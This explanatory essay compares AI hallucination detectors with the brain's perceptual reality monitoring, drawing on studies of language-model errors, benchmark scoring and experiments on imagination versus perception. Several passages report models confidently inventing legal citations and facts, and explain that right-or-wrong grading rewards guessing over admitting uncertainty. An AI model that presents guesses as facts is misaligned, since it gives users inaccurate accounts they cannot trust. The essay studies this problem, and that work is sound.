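# Hallucination detectors compared with the brain's reality monitoring

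## Hallucination, its detectors and the theory they are compared with

Researchers who study AI language models use the word "hallucination" for fluent output that is false or that the given evidence does not support. Legal citations make unusually clear examples because anyone with a law library can check them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and one draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The citation is correctly formatted and refers to page 348 of volume 995 in a series of printed federal decisions, but the ruling that begins on that page is a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

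A detector is any module that scores an AI system's output as supported or unsupported, and the one that caught this citation was among the simplest. Liu and colleagues looked up more than 8,000 generated citations in two legal databases, the free CourtListener and the subscription service Westlaw, and flagged a citation if they found no case or if the name did not match. The check flagged 6.57% of citations from GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight models, compared with as few as 1.23% from mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o.

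Some theorists of consciousness hold that the human brain also contains a checker. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, which the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed with the philosopher Matthias Michel, a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex distinguishes sensory signals caused by the world from imagination and neural noise, and a perception is conscious when this mechanism marks it as reliable. The mechanism clearly resembles a hallucination detector, but the resemblance is harder to assess, partly because detectors work in different ways. Those differences start from how a language model produces text.

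### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the string and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds, and none of them requires looking anything up. After a plausible name of a court case and a comma, a volume number is very likely to follow, then "F.2d", then a page number. The program will produce these numbers whether or not the model learned the correct ones in training.

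The probabilities depend on the context and on parametric memory. The context is the text or image that the model receives at the time of use, including the user's question, any documents that come with it, and the model's own answer so far. Parametric memory is what training stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves unchanged. The network also computes numbers called activations, layer by layer, which change with every input. Researchers can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from them. The finished text doesn't show which words depend more on the context and which depend more on parametric memory.

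Developers can make a model rely somewhat less on its weights and more on its context. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program uses the user's question to fetch passages from a document collection or the web, and places them in the context before the model starts to write. This can improve accuracy considerably. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus, a late-2025 model, scored 30.6% on factual questions without search and 73.2% on a separate part of the test that allowed web search. But the search may fetch the wrong passage, and even with the right one, the model can still write something the passage does not support.

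### Why models hallucinate, and how often

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof goes by way of an easier task: sort strings into valid ones and errors, given a half-and-half mixture of the two. Any language model doubles as a sorter, because one can count a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also generate badly:

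err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of strings that it wrongly classifies as valid or erroneous. |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. When both of these terms are small, a model that cannot tell valid strings from erroneous ones will also generate errors.

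Sorting does not work for facts that follow no pattern. For these, the proof gives a rough lower bound on the model's hallucination rate, equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The page on which a court ruling begins seems to be such a fact, because nothing about the case predicts it.

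Models can also hallucinate when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" all ten times, even though the word was in its context. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to remove confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for its failure to do so. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, zero for declining and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score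 of p − (1−p) · t/(1−t), so answering scores better on average than declining exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points.

Researchers disagree about whether better incentives could ever eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the incentive account as complementary to two others, though the three differ on how much any remedy can achieve. In the first, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The second attributes hallucination partly to the human raters whose judgments steer post-training, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a question-answer database joined to a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for everything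 else and so never hallucinates. The two sides seem to be proving different things, since Xu's theorem concerns a system that must get everything right, while the system in the counterexample may decline to answer.

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that originally had 6,000 questions from six fields, including law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers were wrong. On the October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The scoring rule published with the benchmark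 (Artificial Analysis, 2025) adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so about 22% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses must have been wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. The most accurate model therefore seldom declined when it lacked the right answer.

### Detectors and their scores

The database look-up in the legal study needed only the finished citation. Some detectors also need access to the model while it generates, or several of its answers to the same question. Detectors fall into five broad families. Document checks compare an answer with a set of documents and flag statements that the documents do not support. Measures of context use estimate how far the supplied text, rather than parametric memory, shaped the answer. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model many times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning,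 which would have flagged the three birthdays. Activation classifiers are probes that developers train to distinguish, for example, true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Image-grounding checks test whether a picture given to the model supports what the model wrote about it.

All of these detectors make mistakes, either missing hallucinations or raising false alarms. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 legal excerpts, most of them from briefs that predate AI drafting, planted errors in half of the excerpts, and had AI agents with search tools look for them. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

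Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, describes a detector by its sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the detector's evidence separates signal from noise. The criterion is how strong that evidence must be for the detector to report a signal. For a citation checker, the signal is an invented citation. Suppose a checker gives each of six citations a suspicion score. Three are invented, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three are genuine, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the checker flags everything above 0.65, it catches two of the three inventions and raises no false alarms. With the criterion lowered to 0.35, the checker catches all three but also flags one genuine citation. Sensitivity is the same in both cases because the scores haven't changed.

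AUROC, the usual measure of detectors, measures sensitivity without setting a criterion. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (here an invention) above a random negative one. The six citations make nine such pairs. The invention scores higher in eight of them, and in the ninth it scores 0.4 while the real citation scores 0.6. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

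The two legal agents cannot be ranked in this way. Each set of figures comes from a single operating point, so the GPT-5 agent may have weaker evidence or may just apply a lower threshold. Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on how common the errors are, and Liu and colleagues note that their proportion of planted errors does not match the rate in real generated documents. One of their side results does show that checkers can treat the same thin evidence differently. The test set contained 132 correct citations that are missing from CourtListener. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while the GPT-5 agent flagged 25.0%, partly because it searched elsewhere when the first look-up failed.

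Criteria matter for models as well as for their detectors. The threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' proposal is a criterion for answering, and a model can reach a very low hallucination rate just by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's original benchmark, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little knowledge. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but accuracy also rose by four points, which more caution alone would not have achieved.

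### Higher-order theories and the words of the indicator

The theory in this comparison comes from the science of consciousness. A state is conscious in the sense used here, which philosophers call phenomenal, if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to see a screen or feel an itch, but not to regulate one's hormones. Much of what the visual system does is unconscious in this sense. If an experimenter flashes a shape and quickly covers it with a second one, people may report no experience of the first shape, even though it can speed up their next response. Higher-order theories explain the difference by distinguishing two levels of representation. A first-order representation is about the world, such as the shape on the screen. A higher-order representation is about one of the system's own states, such as the fact that it is now seeing a shape. On these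 theories, the first-order representation can guide behaviour on its own, but there is no experience of the shape until a suitable higher-order representation joins it. Higher-order theorists disagree about what "suitable" means. In Lau's version, it depends on whether the reality monitor classifies the first-order signal as reflecting the world now.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues derive a checklist of 14 "indicator properties" for machines from several theories of this sort. Their working hypothesis is that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and they consider a system with more of the properties a likelier candidate. The 19 authors include Michel, and Lau took part in the discussions behind the paper. A later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), defends the same general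 method. Four of the 14 properties come from higher-order theories, and the second of these is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise".

That indicator closely resembles a description of a hallucination detector, a module that monitors another module's output and separates the reliable part from the rest. If the indicator required nothing more, a company could give its chatbot a mark of consciousness by adding a citation checker, which few people would accept. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which word in the indicator doesn't apply. "Perceptual" is an obvious candidate when the system produces text from text, but much less so when it describes photographs. "Metacognitive" suggests that the monitor has access to the system's own states, which a Westlaw search lacks and a probe on the activations may have. It is also unclear whether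 an invented page number counts as "noise" or as something closer to imagination.

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination in language models "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". They may well be right, but they give no argument for it, and a difference between the two kinds of error would not by itself show that the mechanisms for detecting them differ. Butlin and colleagues also list a companion indicator, which requires a system that forms beliefs, acts on them and has a strong disposition to update them in line with the monitor's output. A hallucination detector can flag a passage in a legal brief without changing anything in the model that wrote the brief.

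## What the reality monitor does, according to the theory

Lau set out perceptual reality monitoring theory in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*. Michel describes the mechanism more compactly in a chapter, *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, which starts from the fact that sensory neurons often fire when the thing they usually signal isn't there.

### Why a brain would need a monitor

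Michel gives three cases in which neurons represent a stimulus that isn't there. Neurons are noisy, and those that respond to faces can fire spontaneously at rates as high as when a face is in view. Working memory also uses the visual areas. When someone has to remember five objects for ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can identify the objects and their locations from activity in these areas, although the brain may store them in a somewhat altered format. And expectation can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus appears. In none of these cases should the person believe that the object is in front of them. Similar activity in the same neurons must therefore lead to a belief only some of the time, and Michel concludes that the brain needs a mechanism to determine when it does.

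Some of this trouble arises because the brain uses its visual areas for more than seeing. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider whether a brain could avoid it. Their example is a person who imagines turning a couch to find out whether it will fit through the front door. The simulation is useful only if the imagined couch behaves like a real one, and the perceptual system is the part of the brain that has learned how objects look as they turn.

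Brain imaging and recordings from single neurons indicate that humans imagine with the same system they use to perceive, so activity in that system may reflect either a real couch or an imagined one. A complete second copy of the system, used only for imagining, would prevent this confusion, but the brain would have to duplicate everything it had learned about how things look, sound and taste. Copying only the scene would take less space, but the brain couldn't use the copy to imagine what happens next. Similarly, nobody can run a video game forward from a photograph of its screen, because the photograph shows the game's state but doesn't contain its rules.

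Whether a system needs to sort imagination from perception depends on how it is built. A brain with one copy of its sensory machinery for imagining and another for perceiving would still have to deal with noise, but it could never mistake a daydream for something it saw.

### The cues

Some signals never reach the monitor. Michel supposes that they are too weak or too brief, or that no pathway leads there. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye have no direct connection to it. A signal that does arrive may come from the outside world, from noise or from top-down activity such as imagining, and the monitor has to infer the source from cues.

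The most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far the current activity rises above the usual background. Absolute activity is a poor guide because it depends on the state of the neurons as well as on the stimulus. Using the ratio requires a value for the background, and Michel thinks it is more plausible that the monitor relies on an assumed value than that it keeps measuring the background.

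Signal strength also helps distinguish imagination from perception. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022), a review of the evidence, gives a partly anatomical explanation. Signals from the eyes travel up through feedforward connections, which drive the next neurons to fire. Imagined signals travel back down from higher visual areas through feedback connections, which mostly adjust firing already under way, and they keep the coarser resolution of the areas where they began. Imagined pictures are therefore usually fainter and less detailed than seen ones. But people with hyperphantasia have extremely vivid imagery and still experience it as imagined, so strength can't be the only cue.

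Voluntary control is another cue. A person can change the colour of an imagined couch at will but not the colour of a real one, so something that changes as the person intends is probably imagined. This cue also fails in both directions, since people partly control what they perceive by choosing where to look and what to attend to, and some mental images arise involuntarily.

Predictability is hard to use as a cue for telling imagined images from seen ones. Images that a person forms on purpose are predictable because the person chose them, but involuntary ones, according to Michel, are usually less predictable than signals from the world. Eye movements may be more informative, because they shift a seen image predictably but don't do this to an imagined one.

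Both papers by Dijkstra and her co-authors conclude that no single cue separates the two sources, so the monitor has to weigh several and can make mistakes. It can even reject a real object. When experimenters use a tiny projector mounted on a contact lens to make an image move exactly with the eye, which objects in the world almost never do, the image usually fades from view. Michel would expect this if the monitor had classified the image as something other than an external object. Sensory neurons also adapt to unchanging input, but Michel cites a 2015 review that found adaptation alone does not account for the evidence.

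### The verdict and its effect on belief

Suppose that activity in the visual cortex signals a red dot. Michel and Lau propose that the monitor uses a pointer to refer to this activity, which is more economical than copying its content and attaching a comment. In a computer, a pointer is a symbol that refers to the place where information is stored. If address 100 holds today's date, a pointer to address 100 refers to the date without containing it, and another part of the program can follow the pointer when it needs the date. The monitor's output combines a pointer to a first-order state with a verdict on that state. Michel's examples are "101 reflects the world as it is right now" and "101 is internally generated", where 101 is the address of the activity that signals the dot. The output is therefore a higher-order representation that refers to the activity without repeating its content.

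The belief system receives the output and follows the pointer. If the verdict is favourable, the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot and that they are seeing it. This disposition remains even if they are told that there is no dot. According to Phillips and Brown's review of Lau's book (both titled *In Consciousness We Trust*), Lau calls this "assertoric force" and finds it in illusions and magic tricks, which still look real to people who know how they work. Michel gives the further example of a headache, which nobody can reason away.

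If damage stopped the activity at address 101 from reaching the monitor, the visual cortex would still signal a red dot, but the person would be unaware of seeing it and would have no urge to believe it was there. Michel argues that this person does not consciously see the dot in any sense, though they may see it unconsciously.

### Where the name "discriminator" comes from

Lau and Michel also call the monitor the discriminator, a term from machine learning. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that developers train against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives both artificial and real examples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies, so the artificial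 examples become increasingly realistic.

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, suggested that the brain learns in a similar way. In his model the visual system is the generator, and it runs in two directions. The feedforward part starts from real sensory data and infers a cause, for example "striped wallpaper". The feedback part starts from a cause and simulates the data that it would produce. Both parts send pairs of data and cause to the discriminator, which estimates whether a given pair began with real data. Let r be the probability of that pair when the process starts from real data, and s its probability when the process starts from a simulation. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible estimate is

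D = r / (r + s)

A pair that is three times as likely to come from real data as from the generator gets a D of 0.75. As the generator improves, r and s become equal for every pair, so D becomes 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance.

Gershman wanted to explain why some inferences feel like seeing and others don't. A person looking at a wallpapered wall seems to see the pattern sharply all the way to the edge of vision, although the eye supplies little detail there. The same person may be just as certain that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but doesn't experience seeing it there. The feeling of reality therefore can't simply be strength of belief. Gershman proposes that people experience whatever content the discriminator classifies as real. The brain simulates the edge of the visual field well enough to get this classification, but doesn't simulate the wall behind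 the head well enough.

Lau calls the discussion "rampantly speculative", and the analogy with generative adversarial networks has a weak point. Training such a network succeeds when the discriminator can no longer tell real from simulated, but a reality monitor has to keep telling them apart for life. Either the brain's simulations never become that good, or the monitor uses cues that aren't in the simulated content, such as voluntary control. Phillips and Brown complain that Lau says little beyond this broad analogy about how the monitor computes whether something is real.

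### Blindsight and peripheral vision as criterion errors

The theory is more specific about how the monitor goes wrong. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they often guess well when made to guess about stimuli there. Michel's explanation, which Lau first proposed in 2008, is that the damage weakens both signals and noise, but the monitor's threshold is still set for the old noise level. Signals that stand out well from the reduced noise are then too weak to meet the threshold.

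Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that with no light present, activity in a healthy visual system varies around a mean of 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and that a light raises the mean to 2. If the monitor classifies any activity above a criterion of 1 as real, it detects 84% of lights and raises a false alarm on 16% of trials without one. Sensitivity, the distance between the two means divided by the spread, is 2.

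If all the activity is halved, the light's mean falls to 1 and both spreads fall to 0.5, so sensitivity is still 2. But with the criterion still at 1, the monitor detects only 50% of lights, with false alarms on 2% of trials. If it learned the new noise level and moved its criterion to 0.5, the original 84% and 16% would return. The table also shows a more severe loss and, in the last row, an increase in noise, all with the criterion at 1.

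| Condition | Noise: mean, spread | Signal: mean, spread | Lights detected | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy central vision | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| All activity halved | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| All activity quartered | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2% | below 0.01% | 2 |
| Noisier peripheral vision | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 69% | 31% | 1 |

With activity at a quarter of its old level, the monitor misses nearly every light. But if an experimenter showed a light in one of two intervals and asked which, a patient who chose the interval with more activity would be right about 92% of the time, the same as before the damage, because comparing two intervals requires no criterion. This roughly matches blindsight, in which patients guess well without reporting any experience. The calculation simplifies the real condition considerably, because a lesion also destroys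 information, which lowers sensitivity, and may not shrink signal and noise in proportion.

In peripheral vision the error seems to run the other way. People raise more false alarms there than in central vision and are too confident in what they report. One explanation Michel gives is that the monitor underestimates how noisy peripheral signals are. In the table's last row, doubling the spread halves sensitivity but nearly doubles the false alarms. If a person feels certain whenever activity passes 3, they would be certain about 16% of lights in healthy central vision and 31% in the noisy periphery, even though they are less accurate there. They would also be certain on 7% of the peripheral trials with no light. Michel cites a similar result from a 2012 experiment. When researchers used stimulation to add noise to the visual cortex, people became worse at a visual discrimination task but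 more confident in their answers.

These calculations describe reports of seeing, and applying them to experience takes a further step. In blindsight, the monitor's own criterion might have shifted, in which case patients experience nothing in the blind field, or patients might only be less willing to say that they saw something. Phillips has argued elsewhere that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. Michel objects that patients also bet poorly on their own accuracy in the blind field. Lau's book gives weight to an experiment in which a patient known as GY was supposed to report where a stimulus was *not*. When it fell in his blind field, he tended to report where it was. Phillips and Brown find it unclear why cautious reporting and weak awareness couldn't explain these results too. They see the same ambiguity in peripheral vision, where a lax criterion might make experience rich but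 unreliable, or might only make people mistake a poor experience for a rich one. The theory explains the pattern of reports in all these cases, but the reports can't serve as evidence about experience until someone separates the monitor's criterion from the one people use to report what they saw.

### Five requirements

The five requirements below for counting as a reality monitor are reconstructed from Lau's and Michel's accounts of the monitor's inputs, verdict and effects. Neither of them gives such a list.

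1. *Common code.* The same states carry perceived and self-generated content. This is what Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea's argument depends on, since a system that imagined in a separate copy would have nothing to confuse.
2. *Origin.* The verdict concerns what caused the state. The monitor may rely on indirect cues and may get the cause wrong, as it seems to with the image projected from a contact lens, but the cause is what it is estimating.
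3. *Internal access.* The monitor reads the state itself. A doctor who hears a patient describe an elephant in the ward, and concludes that the patient is hallucinating, has judged the origin correctly without any access to the patient's visual cortex.
4. *Reference.* The verdict points to that particular state. Someone with a high fever may know that they are liable to see things, but this general warning doesn't identify which of the objects in the room is unreal.
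5. *Effect on belief.* The verdict automatically settles what the system takes to be so, unless other knowledge overrides it. A warning that the system had to look up and could ignore would not be enough.

The texts support some of these more firmly than others. Michel explicitly describes reference and the effect on belief. Common code is really a condition for the problem to arise, and a mechanism in a differently built system could arguably still be called a reality monitor. Reference is the easiest to dispute, because Gershman's discriminator separates the real from the simulated without using pointers.

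Michel sometimes describes the verdict as a matter of how reliably a signal represents the world now, and sometimes as a matter of whether the signal came from outside or within. These usually go together, but a blurred shape at the edge of vision comes from the world and is unreliable, while someone who pictures a dog behind a door may be right about the dog. Among the cues, the signal-to-noise ratio bears mostly on reliability and voluntary control mostly on cause. In blindsight, the signal does come from the world, but the monitor mistakenly treats it as unreliable. The origin requirement here follows the causal reading because Michel says the monitor's main function is to prevent internally generated signals from having the effects that externally caused ones should have. The reliability reading would give a looser requirement, which a mechanism could meet by checking whether content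 is right without checking where it came from.

### Objections

Conscious imagination looks like a counterexample to the theory. If a state is conscious only when the monitor classifies it as reflecting the world now, then an imagined apple, which the monitor should classify as internal, should not be conscious. But Michel writes that a state is conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it, and his sample outputs include "101 is internally generated". So perhaps either classification makes a state conscious, and the classification determines only whether the experience is one of seeing or of imagining.

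But to explain blindsight and noise, the theory also needs the monitor to reject some signals, which stay unconscious. The monitor would then need at least three outcomes: present to the senses, imagined, and not worth passing on. Lau wants separate tags for memory and imagination, but Phillips and Brown ask whether one decision in one system could assign all of them, or whether several mechanisms carry out similar computations for different purposes. A defender could instead say that the monitor initially classifies conscious imagery as real and that other knowledge then corrects the impression. This keeps the original rule, but it is hard to reconcile with people whose imagery is extremely vivid and never seems real to them. Allowing three outcomes seems better, though it makes the theory more complicated than its usual one-sentence summary.

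Theorists also dispute the role of the prefrontal cortex. Victor Lamme and other "local" theorists hold that the right kind of activity in sensory areas is enough for experience. Lau argues against them using binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and experience alternates between the two. He claims that early sensory areas respond equally to both pictures throughout, so the activity that changes with experience must lie further forward in the brain. As Phillips and Brown reply, this counts only against theories on which all early activity is conscious. Lamme's theory requires recurrent activity for experience, in which signals also flow back from later areas to earlier ones, so it is compatible with other early activity being unconscious.

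Michel's positive evidence includes two studies of the lateral prefrontal cortex. One found that activity there differs between items in view and items held in memory. The other found that the visual cortex represents the two similarly, but that the rhythms of prefrontal activity differ. A monitor would need or produce this kind of information, so the prefrontal cortex is a reasonable candidate, but the studies don't show that the difference in activity makes a person consciously experience one item as seen. Studies of brain structure and clinical hallucination bear on the same question. According to Michel, if the prefrontal cortex holds pointers, researchers should be able to tell from its activity whether a person is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily what the stimulus is.

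A defender of the theory could give up the monitor's prefrontal location and keep its mechanism, because Lau defines the monitor by the information processing it performs. But Phillips and Brown point out that animals with no prefrontal cortex presumably have sensory neurons as noisy as ours, and they cope with the noise. If these animals filter it some other way, a defender has to explain whether that filtering is also associated with consciousness and, if it isn't, what the human mechanism adds. Lau is sceptical about consciousness in many animals, so he would probably deny that their filtering is associated with it. Phillips and Brown do not find an explanation in his book of what the human mechanism adds.

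Another objection is that a label of "real" or "internal" leaves out what an experience is like. Seeing red differs from seeing green even if the monitor labels both real. Michel concedes this, and says the theory answers the question of why some states are conscious but not what he calls the "quality question".

For the other, Lau borrows quality space theory, on which red looks the way it does because of how easily the person can tell it from every other colour, such as green (easily) or pink (less easily). The monitor may be well placed to use this information, because similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons in sensory areas. Pointers to similar colours would therefore have similar addresses, and the monitor would implicitly register how alike two experiences are. Smell is a harder case because olfactory areas lack this neat spatial layout. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual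 Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau as claiming that the combined account deals with the hard problem, the question of why any physical process should come with experience, "better than prominent alternative views". Phillips and Brown think it is still easy to conceive of a system that has the monitor but no experience.

In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig make a related objection to a paper in which Fleming and Michel connect consciousness with reality monitoring and planning. They argue that these functions "can be implemented without consciousness", which might leave consciousness with nothing to do. The objection needs an example, but any example can be disputed. If someone builds a monitor into a simple machine and calls the machine unconscious, a defender can reply that it lacks part of the mechanism, or that it is conscious after all. Lau is willing to call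 some fairly simple robots conscious. Whether that is a strength of the theory or a reason to reject it depends on how much weight one gives the intuition that such robots feel nothing.

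## How people tell seeing from imagining

Michel's cues are mostly inferences about what a brain could use to tell an imagined couch from a real one. Experimenters find out what people actually use by mixing real images with imagined ones and asking people what they saw.

### Perky's hidden projector

C. W. Perky pioneered this method in 1910. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, she asked people to look at a point on a screen and picture an object there, such as a tomato, a banana or a leaf, while a hidden projector cast a faint patch of colour of about the right size and shape onto the back of the screen. Her participants ranged from a ten-year-old child to trained observers. Apart from a couple of occasions when someone mishandled the projector, none of them realised that the colour was really there.

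The participants mistook the patches for their own imagery, even though the patches were clearly affecting it. Some were surprised that their imagined banana was upright when they had been trying to picture a horizontal one. Nadine Dijkstra's *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary* (Nautilus, 2021) quotes another participant, who found the image more distinct than usual but added, "I have never tried much."

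Witnesses who weren't imagining anything saw Perky's patches easily, which casts doubt on the idea that a faint percept and a mental image feel the same. When the psychologist Sydney Segal repeated Perky's experiment in the 1960s, her participants noticed the patches too, and she got Perky's result only when she had people relax first. In one of her later versions, some people who were imagining the New York skyline missed a faint picture of a tomato and reported imagining New York at sunset.

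Segal came to think that imagining interferes with seeing. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reviews her measurements. In one experiment, people's sensitivity to a faint stimulus fell from 2.74 to 1.70 when they held an image in mind, while their criterion for reporting it hardly changed. Distraction doesn't seem to explain the loss, because the loss lasts four or five seconds after people clear the image and disappears if they imagine the picture behind the target instead of on top of it. Perky's participants may therefore have missed the patches partly because they were seeing less well, which is different from seeing a patch and mistaking its source.

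### The reality threshold

Modern experiments usually repeat a task many times, which doesn't work with Perky's method because people start looking for a real image once they discover that one may appear. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving hundreds of people online only one critical trial each.

Participants imagined a grating, a patch of parallel stripes tilted left or right, while watching flickering visual noise. After each trial they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was just about visible. For some participants it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others it was perpendicular. They rated their imagery as usual and then said whether a grating had been on the screen. Dijkstra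 and Fleming analyzed data from 272 people, after excluding many who could not tell such faint gratings apart in a later test.

They compared three models of the judgement. In the table, X is the strength of the signal from the screen, V is the strength of the imagery, and α is the weight of the screen signal. In each model, people judge the grating to be real if the quantity in the second column exceeds a threshold.

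| Model | Reality judged from | Vividness rated from | Predicted effect of imagining the same grating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | X | V | None |
| Suppression | αX − V | V | Fewer people call the grating real |
| Mixing | V + αX | V + αX | More people call it real, and those who do report more vivid imagery |

When the real grating matched the imagined one, 41% of participants said that it was real, compared with 25% when the two were perpendicular. The suppression model, a formal version of Perky's result, predicts the opposite, because it assumes that the brain discounts any signal that matches what it meant to imagine. In the matching group, people who called the grating real also rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than those who thought they had only imagined it (2.16). Of the three models, only mixing predicts both results.

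Participants might have misunderstood and rated the vividness of the real grating instead of their imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran the experiment on another 339 people without ever showing a grating. Those who still reported seeing one had rated the vividness of their imagery at 2.8, and the others at 2.29.

In the mixing model, imagined and sensory strength add up, and people take the total for real if it passes what Dijkstra and Fleming call the reality threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5, the value in their simulations, and α is 1. A faint grating that contributes 1 doesn't pass alone, and neither does an imagined one that contributes 1.8, but together they reach 2.8 and the person reports a real grating. An unusually strong mental image of 2.6 would pass with nothing on the screen. On this account, such mistakes are rare in daily life because imagery is usually much weaker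 than sight. Strength is therefore a useful guide to a signal's source, but the total doesn't show how much of it came from the eyes.

One of their findings doesn't fit the model well. Among people who saw the matching grating, those who wrongly dismissed it as imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48 versus 2.11). If everyone used the same threshold, people with vivid imagery should have been the most likely to call the grating real. These people may set a higher threshold because their imagery is stronger, and Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes the threshold harder to set well. They also think the threshold depends on context. In 1910, people looking at a blank screen had little reason to expect a hidden picture, so Perky's participants may have required stronger evidence before believing there was one. Her result might also have been due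 to chance in a small sample.

Other laboratories have found less support for a simple strength account. Reeves notes that people with very vivid imagery show slightly smaller Perky effects than people with moderate imagery. When Azañón, Pounder and colleagues repeated a 2007 study, they found no link between vividness and interference (*Individual variability in mental imagery vividness does not predict perceptual interference*, 2025). Reeves proposes that a matching image strengthens the signal, but that every image also adds noise, which grows with the signal. Imagery would then help people see very faint things and hinder them with clearer ones. This could explain why imagery interferes with seeing in some experiments and helps in others. Reeves's model covers only sensitivity, so it doesn't explain why Dijkstra's participants changed their criterion.

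### Confidence moves with the error

An experiment with only one critical trial per person provides little evidence about whether people can notice that imagery is misleading them. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) gave up the surprise and had each participant do 288 trials in 12 blocks. In each block, people looked for gratings of one tilt while imagining the same grating, the perpendicular one or nothing at all. After every trial they said whether a grating had been there, then moved a slider to show their confidence, from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain". At the end of each block they had to name the tilt they had been imagining, and the analysis excluded blocks in which they got it wrong. The final samples of the two experiments had 102 and 111 people.

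Imagining the target made people report it more often. The criterion, which is zero when people lean neither way and positive when they lean towards answering "absent", fell from 0.22 without imagery to 0.01 with matching imagery in the first experiment, and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. Sensitivity stayed about the same. The effect is modest. By the usual formulas, someone with the average values from the second experiment would detect about 74% of gratings with matching imagery, up from about 70% without it, and would raise false alarms on about 13% of empty trials, up from about 11%.

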